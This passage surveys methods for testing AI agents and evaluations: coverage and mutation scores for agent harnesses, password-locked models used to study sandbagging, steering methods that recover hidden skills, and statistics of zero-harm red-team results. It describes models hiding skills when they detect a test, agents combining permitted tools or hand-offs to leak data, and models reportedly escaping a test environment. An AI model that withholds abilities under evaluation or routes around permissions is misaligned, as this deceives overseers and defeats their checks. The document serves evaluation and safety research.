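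The argument depends most on the list of failure conditions. Engineers testing conventional software can discover a function that nobody thought of by finding code that did not run. But if nobody thinks of a failure condition for a neural network, nothing in the network reveals that it is missing from the list. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to prove such a list complete for a system that operates in the real world. They also leave open how to define an abnormal image, how to test whether data are representative, and how to estimate the probability that a network will fail.

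Even so, it may be easier to show that a network is harmless than to show that it works well. *From Skepticism to Understanding* (Daw and Holloway) describes a network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's power supply. Its developers established innocuity, but they could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness because they could not show that their data were representative enough.

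This kind of argument is easier to make for an aircraft component because its role is limited. The runway networks send two numbers to one computer, and engineers can decide in advance how that computer should treat bad values. A general-purpose language model produces text or code for many people, who may use the output in ways the model's developers do not control. A list of the model's failure conditions would have to include what those people could do with the output.

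## Test suites for agents built from prompts and tools

Developers can list the parts of an agent they build around a language model, even though nobody can list everything the model can do. They write its prompt, choose the tools it may call and set permissions for those tools. If several agents work together, developers also decide which agents may hand tasks to which others. An ordinary program called the *harness* connects these parts by sending messages to the model, carrying out the tool calls it requests and returning the results. Because the list of declared parts is finite, testers can measure how much of it their tests exercise.

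Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) report in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that there is no widely accepted standard for judging whether an agent has been tested adequately, and that practitioners rely instead on project-specific judgments, such as an acceptable failure rate. Statement and branch coverage do not measure which tools an agent picks or how it delegates work.

### Coverage of tools and paths

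Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes five coverage measures for agents. The simplest is *tool coverage*:

*the number of tools that the agent calls during the tests, divided by the number of tools available to it.*

Take an office agent with three tools, which search for documents, read a document and send an email. Suppose that in ten test runs the agent searches and reads but never sends an email. Its tool coverage is 2/3, or 67 percent, and the tester has learned nothing about how it uses email. The table adds invented figures for the other four measures:

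| Measure | What the tester counts | Office agent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Tools called, out of those available | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Decision path | Different sequences of actions and tool calls, out of an estimated total | 4 of about 6 | 67% |
| State | Different situations reached, n, scored as 1 − e^(−n/λ), where λ is the number expected | n = 10, λ = 20 | 39% |
| Boundary | Tool parameters tried at extreme values, such as an empty search | 2 of 4 | 50% |
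| Model | Language models tested, out of those the agent should support | 1 of 2 | 50% |

Bhardwaj combines the five scores with a geometric mean, which gives 53 percent here. A zero on any one measure makes the overall score zero.

Nobody knows how many paths an agent could take, so Bhardwaj estimates the total with a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area. If the tests produce d different paths, of which f1 appear exactly once and f2 exactly twice, the estimated total is d + f1²/(2 × f2). If ten runs of the office agent followed one path six times, another twice, and two others once each, the estimate is 4 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 6 paths. If an eleventh run then follows a new path, the estimate rises to 5 + 3²/(2 × 1) = 9.5, and path coverage falls from 67 percent (4/6) to 53 percent (5/9.5). The lower score is reasonable, because a growing number of one-off paths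 suggests that more remain. However, the estimate extrapolates from the tester's prompts, and somebody with different aims may lead the agent down paths that those prompts would almost never produce.

Tool coverage also counts a single trivial call the same as thorough testing, as Bhardwaj points out. This matters most for a tool that can run any command on a computer, which counts as covered even if the agent only uses it once to list the files in a folder.

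Bhardwaj expects test suites with higher coverage to find more faults, but the reported experiments mainly measure how much agents' behaviour varies and how efficiently testers can detect changes in it. Experiments with deliberately planted faults were still in preparation. Researchers made a similar assumption about neuron coverage, and the evidence did not support it well.

### Permissions and hand-offs

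To support a claim that an agent cannot do something, testers also need to try the calls its developers forbid. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) draw a group of agents as a graph and derive four lists from it: the agents, the permitted pairings of agent and tool, the forbidden pairings, and the hand-offs. Coverage is the share of each list for which the tests produce evidence.

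The main example is an airline's customer service system with three agents. A triage agent receives each request and passes it either to an agent that answers common questions with a lookup tool or to one that changes seats with a seat-changing tool. Each tool is forbidden to the other two agents. Both specialists can hand the conversation back to the triage agent. The tests therefore have 13 items to cover, made up of 3 agents, 2 permitted agent-tool pairings, 4 forbidden pairings and 4 hand-offs.

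A test covers a permitted pairing if the agent calls the tool. When the pairing is forbidden, an agent that makes no call may have respected the restriction or may never have had a reason to break it. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore count a forbidden pairing as covered only if there is explicit evidence, such as a refusal or a blocked call in the log.

The method was tried on ten systems with 403 items in total. A language model wrote user requests meant to trigger each item without naming the tool or agent. It had up to five attempts per item and could revise the request after seeing the result of the previous attempt. The requests triggered 45 of the 65 permitted tool uses and 31 of the 41 hand-offs. They also led agents to attempt 23 of the 248 forbidden calls, and six of the ten systems had at least one such violation.

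Tests aimed at the other 225 forbidden pairings did not produce the forbidden call. Kahani and Bagherzadeh say that this does not absolutely guarantee safety. The same method also failed to trigger 20 of the 65 calls that agents were allowed to make, so it can miss calls that are possible. Some of those 20 failures happened because the test setup listed items as tools that the agents could not call, but others happened because the request never reached the right agent.

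The airline system, for example, has an official result of 0 violations out of 4. But in the test that tried to make the seat agent use the lookup tool, the log shows that the triage agent attempted to use it, which broke one of the other three restrictions. The requests written to test that restriction had not revealed the problem. Kahani and Bagherzadeh list the attempt as "off-target" and cite it as evidence that their recording works.

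### Faults planted in a prompt

Testers can also make mutants of an agent by planting faults in its prompt, but because a prompt is ordinary prose, a small change in wording may not change the model's behavior. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, Rehan (2026) therefore plants faults that change the prompt's meaning.

In this method, one AI coding agent writes tests from a specification, and another revises the prompt until it passes them. A third then creates the mutants:

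1. It takes the finished prompt and one fault from a list, such as "allow actions without identity verification".
2. It rewrites the prompt to include the fault while keeping the text plausible.
3. It runs an *activation probe*, a separate test that checks whether the agent now misbehaves. If five attempts fail to produce the misbehaviour, the mutant is left out of the score.
4. The test program runs the original tests on each remaining mutant. A mutant counts as killed if at least one test fails.

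The probe is necessary because a model may not follow a faulty instruction. If a mutant behaves normally, the fact that it passes the tests does not reveal a gap in them.

Rehan applied the method to agents for customer support, data analysis, incident response and expense approval, with six or seven faults each. About 87 percent of the planned faults activated. The average mutation score ranged from 86 to 100 percent, depending on the agent. The tests missed, in one of three runs, a data analysis agent that invented numbers and, in both of the runs that produced a working prompt, an incident response agent that skipped the written procedure. For the second version of each specification, the tests caught every mutant.

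These scores may be too high because they exclude faults that never activate. If 13 of 100 planned faults never activate and the tests detect the other 87, the score is 100 percent. Rehan acknowledges that some of the excluded faults may be real blind spots. The agent that writes the tests also receives the specification, which lists the faults, so the scores may be weak evidence of how well the tests detect faults that nobody listed.

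Random test failures can also raise the score. The customer support agent typically had 47 tests. If each had a 1 percent chance of failing at random, at least one would fail about 38 percent of the time, and the mutant would count as killed. Bhardwaj avoids this by running the original agent and the mutant repeatedly and counting a kill only when the overall verdict changes or the results differ significantly.

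Rehan also reports that the language model that wrote the tests avoided hostile or profane inputs because of its safety training, even when a test of abuse detection needed them. Rehan recommends that people write those tests.

Even a perfect mutation score shows only that the tests catch the planted faults. Mutation testing relies on the *coupling effect*, the assumption that tests that catch simple faults will also catch complicated ones. Bhardwaj notes that nobody has validated this assumption at scale for agents.

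### How thoroughly developers test the harness

Developers can tell an agent in its prompt not to use a tool, or they can make the harness reject calls to it. If the harness rejects every call, the agent can't use that tool, whatever the model tries. The restriction then depends on ordinary code, which engineers can test with the classical methods.

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined how well developers do this. They chose ten open-source agents with at least 10,000 GitHub stars each and traced which harness code depends on the model's output, such as the code that reads a requested tool call and decides whether to allow it. They then ran the developers' existing tests and planted faults in this code to calculate a mutation score.

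| Agent | Lines executed | Branches taken | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code (highest) | 92.83% | 83.09% | 70.94% |
| OpenClaw | 56.73% | 50.55% | 53.18% |
| RD-Agent (lowest) | 5.39% | 6.73% | 3.58% |
| Average of all ten | 44.27% | 41.18% | 33.60% |

On average, the tests missed about two thirds of the planted faults. Many of the missed faults were in code that no test ran, but about a quarter of all the planted faults were in code that the tests ran without failing. In eight of the ten agents, line coverage was lower for the code that handles model output than for the project as a whole.

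Xiong and colleagues also looked at a random sample of 700 decisions in this code. The tests tried every outcome for only about 26 percent of them and never reached about half. The share with every outcome tested was 38 percent for decisions about tool calls, probably because each tool has a defined format that makes valid test inputs easier to write. It was lowest, at 14 percent, for decisions that coordinate an agent's work, since a test may have to recreate a long history of earlier steps to reach them. The sample included 30 policy guards, which check whether a rule allows an action. The tests didn't try every outcome for 15 of these, so a guard may have been in use without tests showing both that it blocks forbidden actions and that it allows permitted ones.

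Kimi Code's developers got better results with reusable stand-ins for the model, its tools and its environment, which made unusual situations easier to set up. Xiong and colleagues built HarnessTester, a test generator that uses a language model to construct such situations for other agents. It found 122 faults in the latest versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown.

One of these was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Its harness is supposed to remove passwords and other secrets from the saved history, but it missed secrets stored in a list inside another list. A developer who tested the harness with a password in a simple field would have seen it removed and could easily have concluded that the harness never saves passwords.

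HarnessTester still misses most faults. Xiong and colleagues gave it 250 faults that developers had already fixed, along with the location of each. It found 43, while the best existing tools they compared it with found 2.

### Empty passes and paired controls

A test for something that should *not* happen can pass because the system is broken. *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem in a benchmark where 19 language models each write complete harnesses from a development document. Each harness is checked by 328 tests. The tests replace the harness's language model with a fixed script, so the harness receives the same requests every time.

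One rule requires file tools to stay inside the *workspace*, the folder where the agent works. To test it, Ge and colleagues put a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) in the workspace and point it to a file outside. The script sends the harness a request to open the link with its read tool. The test passes if the outside file's content does not appear in the messages the harness sends to the model.

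A harness whose read tool returns nothing at all would also pass. Ge and colleagues call this a vacuous pass and pair the test with positive controls, requests that must succeed if the test can detect anything. One control uses the same read tool on a link to a file inside the workspace. Another opens the original link with a command-line tool, which the rule does not restrict. The table applies the test and both controls to five possible harnesses:

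| Harness | Read tool, link to outside | Read tool, link to inside | Command line, link to outside | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | No content | Content | Content | Pass |
| Read tool always returns nothing | No content | No content | Content | Fail |
| Read tool refuses every link | No content | No content | Content | Fail |
| Follows the rule, but its command line is broken | No content | Content | No content | Fail |
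| Has no restriction | Content | Content | Content | Fail |

Without the controls, the first four harnesses would all pass. The inside link exposes the broken read tool and the one that refuses every link. The fourth harness follows the rule, but it fails because the testers cannot confirm that the outside file was readable.

Ge and colleagues use at least one control for 130 of their 328 tests, and a failed control turns a pass into a fail. Other tests need a different control, which reads an ordinary file to check that its content reaches the messages being observed. These controls give a clear yes or no because a script drives the harness. With a real language model, a control may succeed only some of the time, so its detection rate affects how much weight a null result deserves.

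To pass the command-line control, a harness must let the agent read the outside file from the command line, so the result cannot show that the agent is unable to read files outside the workspace. It supports only the narrower claim that the read tool does not follow this link out of the workspace.

### Combinations and undeclared routes

A test suite can cover every declared tool and still miss what an agent can do by combining them. The office agent could search for a confidential contract, read it and email it to a stranger. Three tests that each use one tool harmlessly would reach 100 percent tool coverage without trying that combination. Three tools allow 88,572 sequences of one to ten calls, even before counting different searches, documents and recipients.

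Permissions have the same weakness when several agents work together. Suppose one agent may read contracts but not send email, and it can hand tasks to a second agent that may send email but not read contracts. The first could include a contract's text in a hand-off, and the second could then email it. Every call and hand-off would be permitted.

Some tools also let an agent do far more than their names suggest. An agent with a command-line tool can start other programs, and it may be able to write a new one for a task that none of its declared tools performs. Developers can forbid the routes they know about, but Kahani and Bagherzadeh derive no tests from pairings that developers neither permitted nor forbade.

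An agent may also find a way out through a weakness in the harness, the test environment or the network. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an isolated test environment and entered another company's systems (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*). Tests can cover all of an agent's listed tools, permissions and hand-offs and still miss weaknesses that its developers have not yet discovered.

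## Models with a planted hidden skill

Evaluators can check an AI evaluation by having one team hide a skill in a model, so that ordinary prompts do not bring it out, and another team try to recover it. If the second team fails, its null results on other models deserve less trust. If it succeeds, it may still miss skills that nobody planted. The method is similar to mutation testing, in which software engineers plant known faults in a program and count how many their tests detect. Engineers have faced the same doubt since the 1970s, that tests which detect planted faults may miss real ones.

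### The assumptions behind mutation testing

Detecting a planted fault tells testers nothing new about the program, since they put the fault there themselves. It matters only if planted faults are a guide to real ones. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, set out the reasoning. They start from the *competent programmer hypothesis*, which holds that a competent programmer who understands the task writes a program that is either correct or close to a correct one. Let Φ be the set of programs close to the program P. Testers then look for a set of tests that meets two conditions:

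- P gives the right output on every test.
- Every program in Φ that behaves differently from P gives a different output on at least one test.

If the tests meet both conditions and Φ contains a correct program, then P is correct. Both programs give the right output on every test, so by the second condition they must behave the same on all inputs. P can be wrong only if no correct program is close to it, in which case Budd and colleagues call P "pathological".

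Φ usually contains far too many programs to try, so testers use a small subset, the simple mutants. They rely on the coupling effect between simple and complicated faults, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward presented in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978) as an observation about many programs and a way to save work.

Budd and colleagues proved that the coupling effect holds for some decision tables. A decision table is a list of rules, each giving the actions to take for a combination of conditions. A rule marks every condition as "yes", "no" or "don't care", and a mutant changes one "don't care" to "yes" or "no". If no two rules have the same actions, and a few other assumptions hold, tests that kill all the mutants will distinguish the table from every other table with the same conditions and actions. For a table with 20 conditions and 8 rules, 320 tests are enough to kill the mutants,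 out of more than a million possible combinations of conditions.

The effect can fail if two rules have the same actions. Budd and colleagues give an example with four conditions in which eight tests kill every mutant of one table. A second table gives the same results on all eight tests but behaves differently on another input.

The competent programmer hypothesis describes honest slips. It gives no reason to expect that a function somebody hid on purpose will resemble a mutant.

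### Whether mutants predict real faults

Andrews (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) contrasts the finding about mutants with later work by Gopinath and colleagues, who found that real bugs differed significantly from mutants.

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) studied 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, they compared the developers' tests with and without the test that exposed it. If adding that test also killed a mutant that the other tests had missed, they counted the fault as coupled to a mutant.

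By this measure, 73 percent of the faults were coupled to mutants. Just and colleagues examined the other 95 by hand and thought that better mutants could represent 32 of them. In one of these, the programmer searched for the first dot in a name instead of the last. They could not think of a suitable kind of mutant for the remaining 63, about one in six of all the faults. Tests that kill every mutant could still miss any of these faults.

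Just and colleagues also found that test sets with higher mutation scores detected more real faults, even when they compared only mutants in code that both sets had executed. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) objected that this analysis ignored the number of tests. A larger set tends to kill more mutants and find more faults simply because it is larger. When they let the size vary, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection lay between 0.35 and 0.75, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Among test sets of equal size, the correlations fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

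Mutants were still useful for improving the tests. Papadakis and colleagues took test sets of equal size and looked at the tenth with the highest mutation scores. Among the faults that these sets detected significantly more often than average, the improvement averaged 11 percent for Java and 46 percent for C. Detection did not improve significantly for 40 percent of the Java faults. Fewer than 1 percent of the mutants behaved like the real faults, so most of a mutation score comes from mutants that are largely unrelated to those faults.

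Test size seems to matter less when language models write the tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, examined more than 100,000 tests by 11 models. Mutation scores helped compare the models when testers could assume the code had no bugs. The method did not apply when the code might already contain a bug, because mutation testing starts from tests that the code passes. Testers would have to discard any test that exposed the bug before calculating a score.

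For neural networks, how testers make a mutant also matters. They can corrupt the training data or training program and retrain the network, or they can edit a trained network directly. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, found that mutants made by retraining behaved significantly more like real faults. However, they cite a comparison in which editing a trained network was about 150 times faster.

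### Recovering a skill behind a password

The number of questions in an AI evaluation shows how much the evaluators tried, but not whether they would have noticed the skill. Coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run, has the same limitation. *Mind the Gap* (2023) compared how well two cryptocurrency projects test their core code for checking transactions. Bitcoin's tests executed 98.7 percent of the statements and detected about 76 percent of the mutants, which are copies of the code with a small deliberate change. Algorand's tests executed 90 percent of the statements but detected 99.7 percent of the mutants.

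To measure detection in language models, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, introduced models that perform well only if the prompt contains a password. Without it, a *password-locked model* answers like a much weaker model. The researchers can use the password to measure the full ability, and then test whether an elicitation method recovers it without the password. The share recovered is

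*(score after elicitation − score without the password) / (score with the password − score without the password).*

If a model scores 30 percent without the password, 80 percent with it and 70 percent after elicitation, the method has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden percentage points, or 80 percent of the gap.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on coding problems, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explanations of mistakes in code. They concentrated on *fine-tuning*, which is further training for an already trained model. In most experiments, the model learned from demonstrations, which are examples of good answers. In others, they used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes its own attempts and training favours those a grader marks as correct.

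| What the evaluators had | What they recovered |
|---|---|
| A single good demonstration | Often most of the hidden ability, on tasks with long answers |
| A few hundred correct multiple-choice answers | Most of the hidden ability |
| Good explanations of mistakes in code | Some of it, but well short of the score with the password |
| Any number of answers from a weaker model | More than the weaker model's own ability, but often far less than the locked model's |
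| Only a way to grade answers | Most of it for coding and for explaining mistakes, but less for mathematics |

Reinforcement learning had trouble with mathematics because the locked model began by imitating a model that was very bad at it. Training can only favour correct answers if the model sometimes produces them. In one version, the model made 640 attempts in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in total. If it solves 1 percent of the problems at the start, the first round gives it about six correct answers to learn from. If it solves one in a million, it has about a 3 percent chance of finding even one correct answer in all 50 rounds.

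Training on demonstrations in one locked subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. But training only on subjects that were not locked was not very effective. Evaluators therefore need good examples from the area that worries them, and Greenblatt and colleagues point out that people may be unable to provide these if the hidden skill exceeds human ability.

### The Elicitation Game and its successors

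Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game*. They used password-locked models and *circuit-broken* ones, in which further training disrupts the internal activity behind the hidden skill. The tasks were multiple-choice questions and code generation. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) summarise the results in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. Prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out hidden skills, but only fine-tuning worked for code generation. *Activation steering*, which adds a fixed amount to the numbers inside the model as it runs, failed.

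Le and colleagues then found that a different form of steering works on most password-locked models. They compare the model's internal activity when it answers honestly with its activity when it withholds the answer. The difference gives a direction, and the activity at any moment has a position along it. If h is the list of numbers that describes the activity, v is the direction (scaled to length 1) and t is the position in the honest case, they replace h with

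*h − (h · v)v + t v.*

The formula replaces the current position, h · v, with the honest position and leaves everything else unchanged. Le and colleagues call this *reference-grafting*.

The exact position mattered in one small model, where it was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. As the researchers moved the position from −28 towards 68, accuracy stayed low until roughly 31, about 61 percent of the way, and then rose sharply. Setting the position to 0, a common way to switch off a feature, recovered only 26 percent of the hidden ability. An evaluator who tried only small changes would have seen almost no improvement and could have concluded that the model had no hidden skill.

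Reference-grafting recovered between 94 and 101 percent of the hidden ability in eleven password-locked models. A figure above 100 means the model did slightly better than it had with the password. Le and colleagues also tried the method on three models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. It recovered 99 and 94 percent in two but only 44 percent in the third. For code generation, the method worked on models that specialise in code but was unreliable on a general one. It failed completely on a circuit-broken model, whose answers remained incoherent.

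The method needs a few examples of the model answering honestly. In these experiments, the researchers knew the password or some other condition that would make the model answer honestly. Evaluators who suspect an unknown lock would first have to find such a condition.

They would also need access to the model's internals. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) says that its methods have this limitation, and that anyone with that access can already bring out hidden skills by fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes interventions on attention heads, the parts of a model that combine information from different places in a text. It also cites evidence that tools for detecting deception from internal activity vary between models and do not generalise well.

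Noticing that a model is hiding a skill can be harder than recovering it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, found that auditors could not reliably tell underperforming models from ordinary ones, although training on correct demonstrations restored the hidden performance.

### How locked skills differ from undeveloped ones

Mutation testing makes small changes to a program that is probably almost correct, and the competent programmer hypothesis gives some reason to expect real faults to be similar to these changes. A planted lock artificially blocks a skill that the model still has. No well-supported hypothesis explains how skills become hidden in ordinary training, so nobody knows how closely planted locks resemble natural cases.

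Greenblatt and colleagues list several ways their password-locked models may differ from models whose skills are hidden without a planted lock. Their locks follow a simple rule, while a natural barrier might depend on the context in complicated ways. When given the password, most of the locked models imitate a separate model that the researchers had trained to do well on the task, which may have made the hidden skill unusually easy to bring out. A model without a planted lock might never show the hidden skill in its own attempts, so reinforcement learning would have nothing to reward.

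A model may also score zero for reasons that have nothing to do with a lock. Suppose three models all fail to complete a long hacking exercise:

- Model A can do it but withholds the skill unless the prompt contains a password.
- Model B knows each step but loses track of its progress until somebody gives it a tool for keeping notes.
- Model C lacks the knowledge but would acquire it from 1,000 training examples.

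Only Model A resembles a password-locked model. Unlocking it is no evidence that a team could build the right tool for Model B or choose the right training for Model C. An attacker might do either, so a claim that the attacker can't get a capability from a model has to cover both. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their models are not meant to represent gains from tools or from training that teaches new abilities.

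Mutation testing has a similar weakness, because it changes existing code and cannot represent missing code. Paul and Holmes (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores*, looked for documented behaviours that the tests of ten Java libraries did not check. They found such gaps in almost 30 percent of the methods (named blocks of code) with a perfect mutation score. For example, one method is documented as always returning the same empty array. Its only test checks that the array is empty, so it would pass even if the method returned a new empty array each time.

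### Whether recovery carries over

In software testing, Just and colleagues could check mutants (deliberately planted bugs) against 357 real faults. Nobody has a comparable collection of hidden skills that arose naturally in AI models. Greenblatt and colleagues planted their own because, they say, only a few natural elicitation failures are known.

Researchers could collect cases in which a model failed an evaluation and a later team brought out the skill without teaching it. They could give several elicitation methods to teams that do not know the answer, and check whether the methods that recover the most planted ability also recover the most natural ability. They would need to keep the effort equal, because more effort may improve both results, just as a larger set of software tests catches more planted bugs and more real ones.

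Results do not carry over reliably even between planted skills. Le and colleagues found that, within one type of lock, a direction learned from school science questions also unlocked hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects, which suggests that evaluators can practise on harmless material. But the direction for models fine-tuned to withhold answers did not work on models that were only instructed to give wrong answers.

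Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those that acquired the lock later. This is a reason to test evaluators on several types of barrier, including ones that formed early in training. Ahmed and colleagues similarly found that mutants made before training were more realistic.

### What corresponds to an equivalent mutant

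Testers have to recognise equivalent mutants to leave them out of the mutation score. Budd and colleagues showed that a computer could always generate adequate tests only if it could also decide whether any two programs in the set behave the same, and no computer can decide this for most programming languages.

Training a language model to hide a planted skill can fail in two ways. It may destroy the skill, leaving evaluators with nothing to recover, or the model may still show the skill without the password, so that evaluators find it with no effort. Neither model should count toward the score. Researchers can identify both by testing the model with and without the password, much as a tester who plants a fault in an agent's prompt first checks that the agent misbehaves.

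Evaluators have no password to try on a new model. If repeated efforts do not produce the skill, the model may lack it or the skill may be too well hidden, and the results look the same either way. Evaluators can use planted skills to estimate how often a method misses a skill that is present, but this estimate does not show which explanation applies to the new model.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model a new skill, which can make the model look as if it had been hiding that skill. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of translating single French words into English. A prompt asking the model to act as a professional translator may bring out an existing skill, while a prompt containing a French–English dictionary supplies the answers. Training can also supply answers, on a larger scale. To check for this, evaluators can apply the same training to a comparable model known to lack the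 skill. If that model's score rises just as much, the training probably taught the skill.

Whether this distinction matters depends on the claim. A skill that the training taught still counts if an attacker could fine-tune the model, because the attacker could teach it the same skill, but it doesn't count if users can only send prompts.

### When a model recognises a test

Mutation testing assumes that a program behaves the same way under test as in use, which is not always true even of ordinary machines. Greenblatt and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions from inspectors. A language model might likewise give worse answers when the prompt suggests that it is being evaluated.

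Le and colleagues studied a small model that had learned to underperform on tests. It answered about 85 percent of school science questions correctly in ordinary contexts, but only 4 percent when the prompt indicated a test, even in wording that was not in its training data. Reference-grafting recovered 99 percent of the difference.

The low score was itself a clue that the model was hiding knowledge. On questions with four options, random guessing would get about 25 percent right, so a model that scores 4 percent must know many of the answers to avoid them. A password-locked model gives no such clue, because it performs like a weaker model. Open-ended tasks have no guessing rate for comparison, so evaluators would see only a poor result.

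Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. However, a model may recognise a test and still do its best.

If a model withholds a skill during tests, asking more test questions will not reveal it, because they all share whatever feature triggers the withholding. A thousand failures would put a low upper bound on the model's success rate in tests but would be little evidence of its success rate elsewhere. Evaluators can try to make their tests look like ordinary use, but they cannot be sure they have removed every sign of a test.

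If evaluators practise only on models that reveal a hidden skill when given a password, they have not checked whether their methods work on a model that hides a skill when it detects signs of a test. At least some of the planted models should therefore hide their skill in this way. The methods may still fail on a new model that recognises signs the planted models would ignore.

### What a missed skill proves

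Defenders of planted skills can accept all these differences and still argue that the exercise is worthwhile. If an evaluation misses a skill known to be present, it is inadequate for finding skills of that kind. This conclusion does not depend on the coupling effect, since one miss disproves the claim that the evaluation would have found the skill. An assumption about how planted skills resemble natural ones is needed only if the evaluation finds the planted skill and we want to conclude that it would find natural ones too.

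Planted skills can also help evaluators improve their methods, whatever the final score means. If a team recovers 20 percent of a planted ability with prompts and 95 percent with fine-tuning, it learns that its prompts were too weak for that model. Papadakis and colleagues found that mutants similarly helped testers build better tests, even though mutant scores predicted real faults poorly.

When an evaluation misses a planted skill, some of the claims it supports may still be true. Andrews found that hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones, and a planted lock could likewise be harder to open than any natural barrier. If the password is ten random letters, there are about 141 trillion possibilities, so a member of the public who can only send prompts will almost certainly never type it. An evaluation based on prompts may miss the skill and still be right that this person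 could not use it. But it would be wrong about someone who can fine-tune the model, and it may be wrong about a natural barrier that opens to a phrase many users would try.

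## What zero harmful answers in 520 prompts shows

AdvBench is a list of 520 requests for harmful help, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Researchers use it to test whether a language model will comply with such requests. If a model answers each prompt once and none of its answers is harmful, it might never give a harmful answer to such a prompt, or it might do so too rarely for 520 attempts to reveal it. Statistics can put an upper limit on how often the model gives harmful answers, but only under assumptions that are hard to meet in practice.

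### The highest rate that a clean result allows

Let p be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to a prompt of this kind. If the answers are independent of each other, the chance of 520 harmless answers in a row is (1 − p)^520, which shrinks as p grows. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

*(1 − p)^520 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) = 0.0057.*

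If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57 percent at 95 percent confidence, or about one in 174, as Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A model at that bound would give about 5,700 harmful answers to a million similar prompts.

For n prompts, the bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*. For 520 prompts it gives 0.58 percent.

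A single harmful answer would raise the exact bound to 0.91 percent, or one in 110. Evaluators need exact calculations because the usual error bar, which assumes that results follow a bell curve, has a width that depends on the observed rate and shrinks to zero when that rate is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that such error bars usually understate the uncertainty greatly on small benchmarks.

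Engineers use the same formula to decide how many times a product must work without failing. In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) apply it to software that estimates customers' ages in shops, where the serious mistake is to take a child for an adult. The software has to judge 59 children in a row correctly to show with 95 percent confidence that it makes this mistake less than 5 percent of the time. They treat the number as a rule of thumb because the formula assumes that every child is equally hard to judge, when some are harder than others. They also leave very young children out of their examples, since easy cases would make the software look better than it is. A list of harmful requests has the same problem if it includes many that almost any model would refuse.

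A model can also pass by luck. The table shows how often this happens, using Kaur's figures:

| True rate of harmful answers | Passes 520 prompts | Passes 2,100 prompts | Passes 10,000 prompts | Prompts needed to cut this to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
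| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

A model that gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 prompts on average will more likely than not give none on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is still too few to catch such a model 95 percent of the time.

### How much a clean result should change an estimate

The probability that the model is safe depends partly on what evaluators had reason to believe before the test, so the upper bound alone does not give it. Kaur therefore uses a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the odds before the test that the model is dangerous by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence of safety.

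In Kaur's main comparison, the acceptable model gives harmful answers half as often as the dangerous one. If the dangerous model's rate is p, a clean result on n prompts has the ratio

*((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n.*

Suppose the evaluators start with a 50 percent probability that the model is dangerous. After 520 prompts, the probability becomes:

| Dangerous rate | Acceptable rate | After no harmful answers | After one harmful answer |
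|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 49% | 66% |

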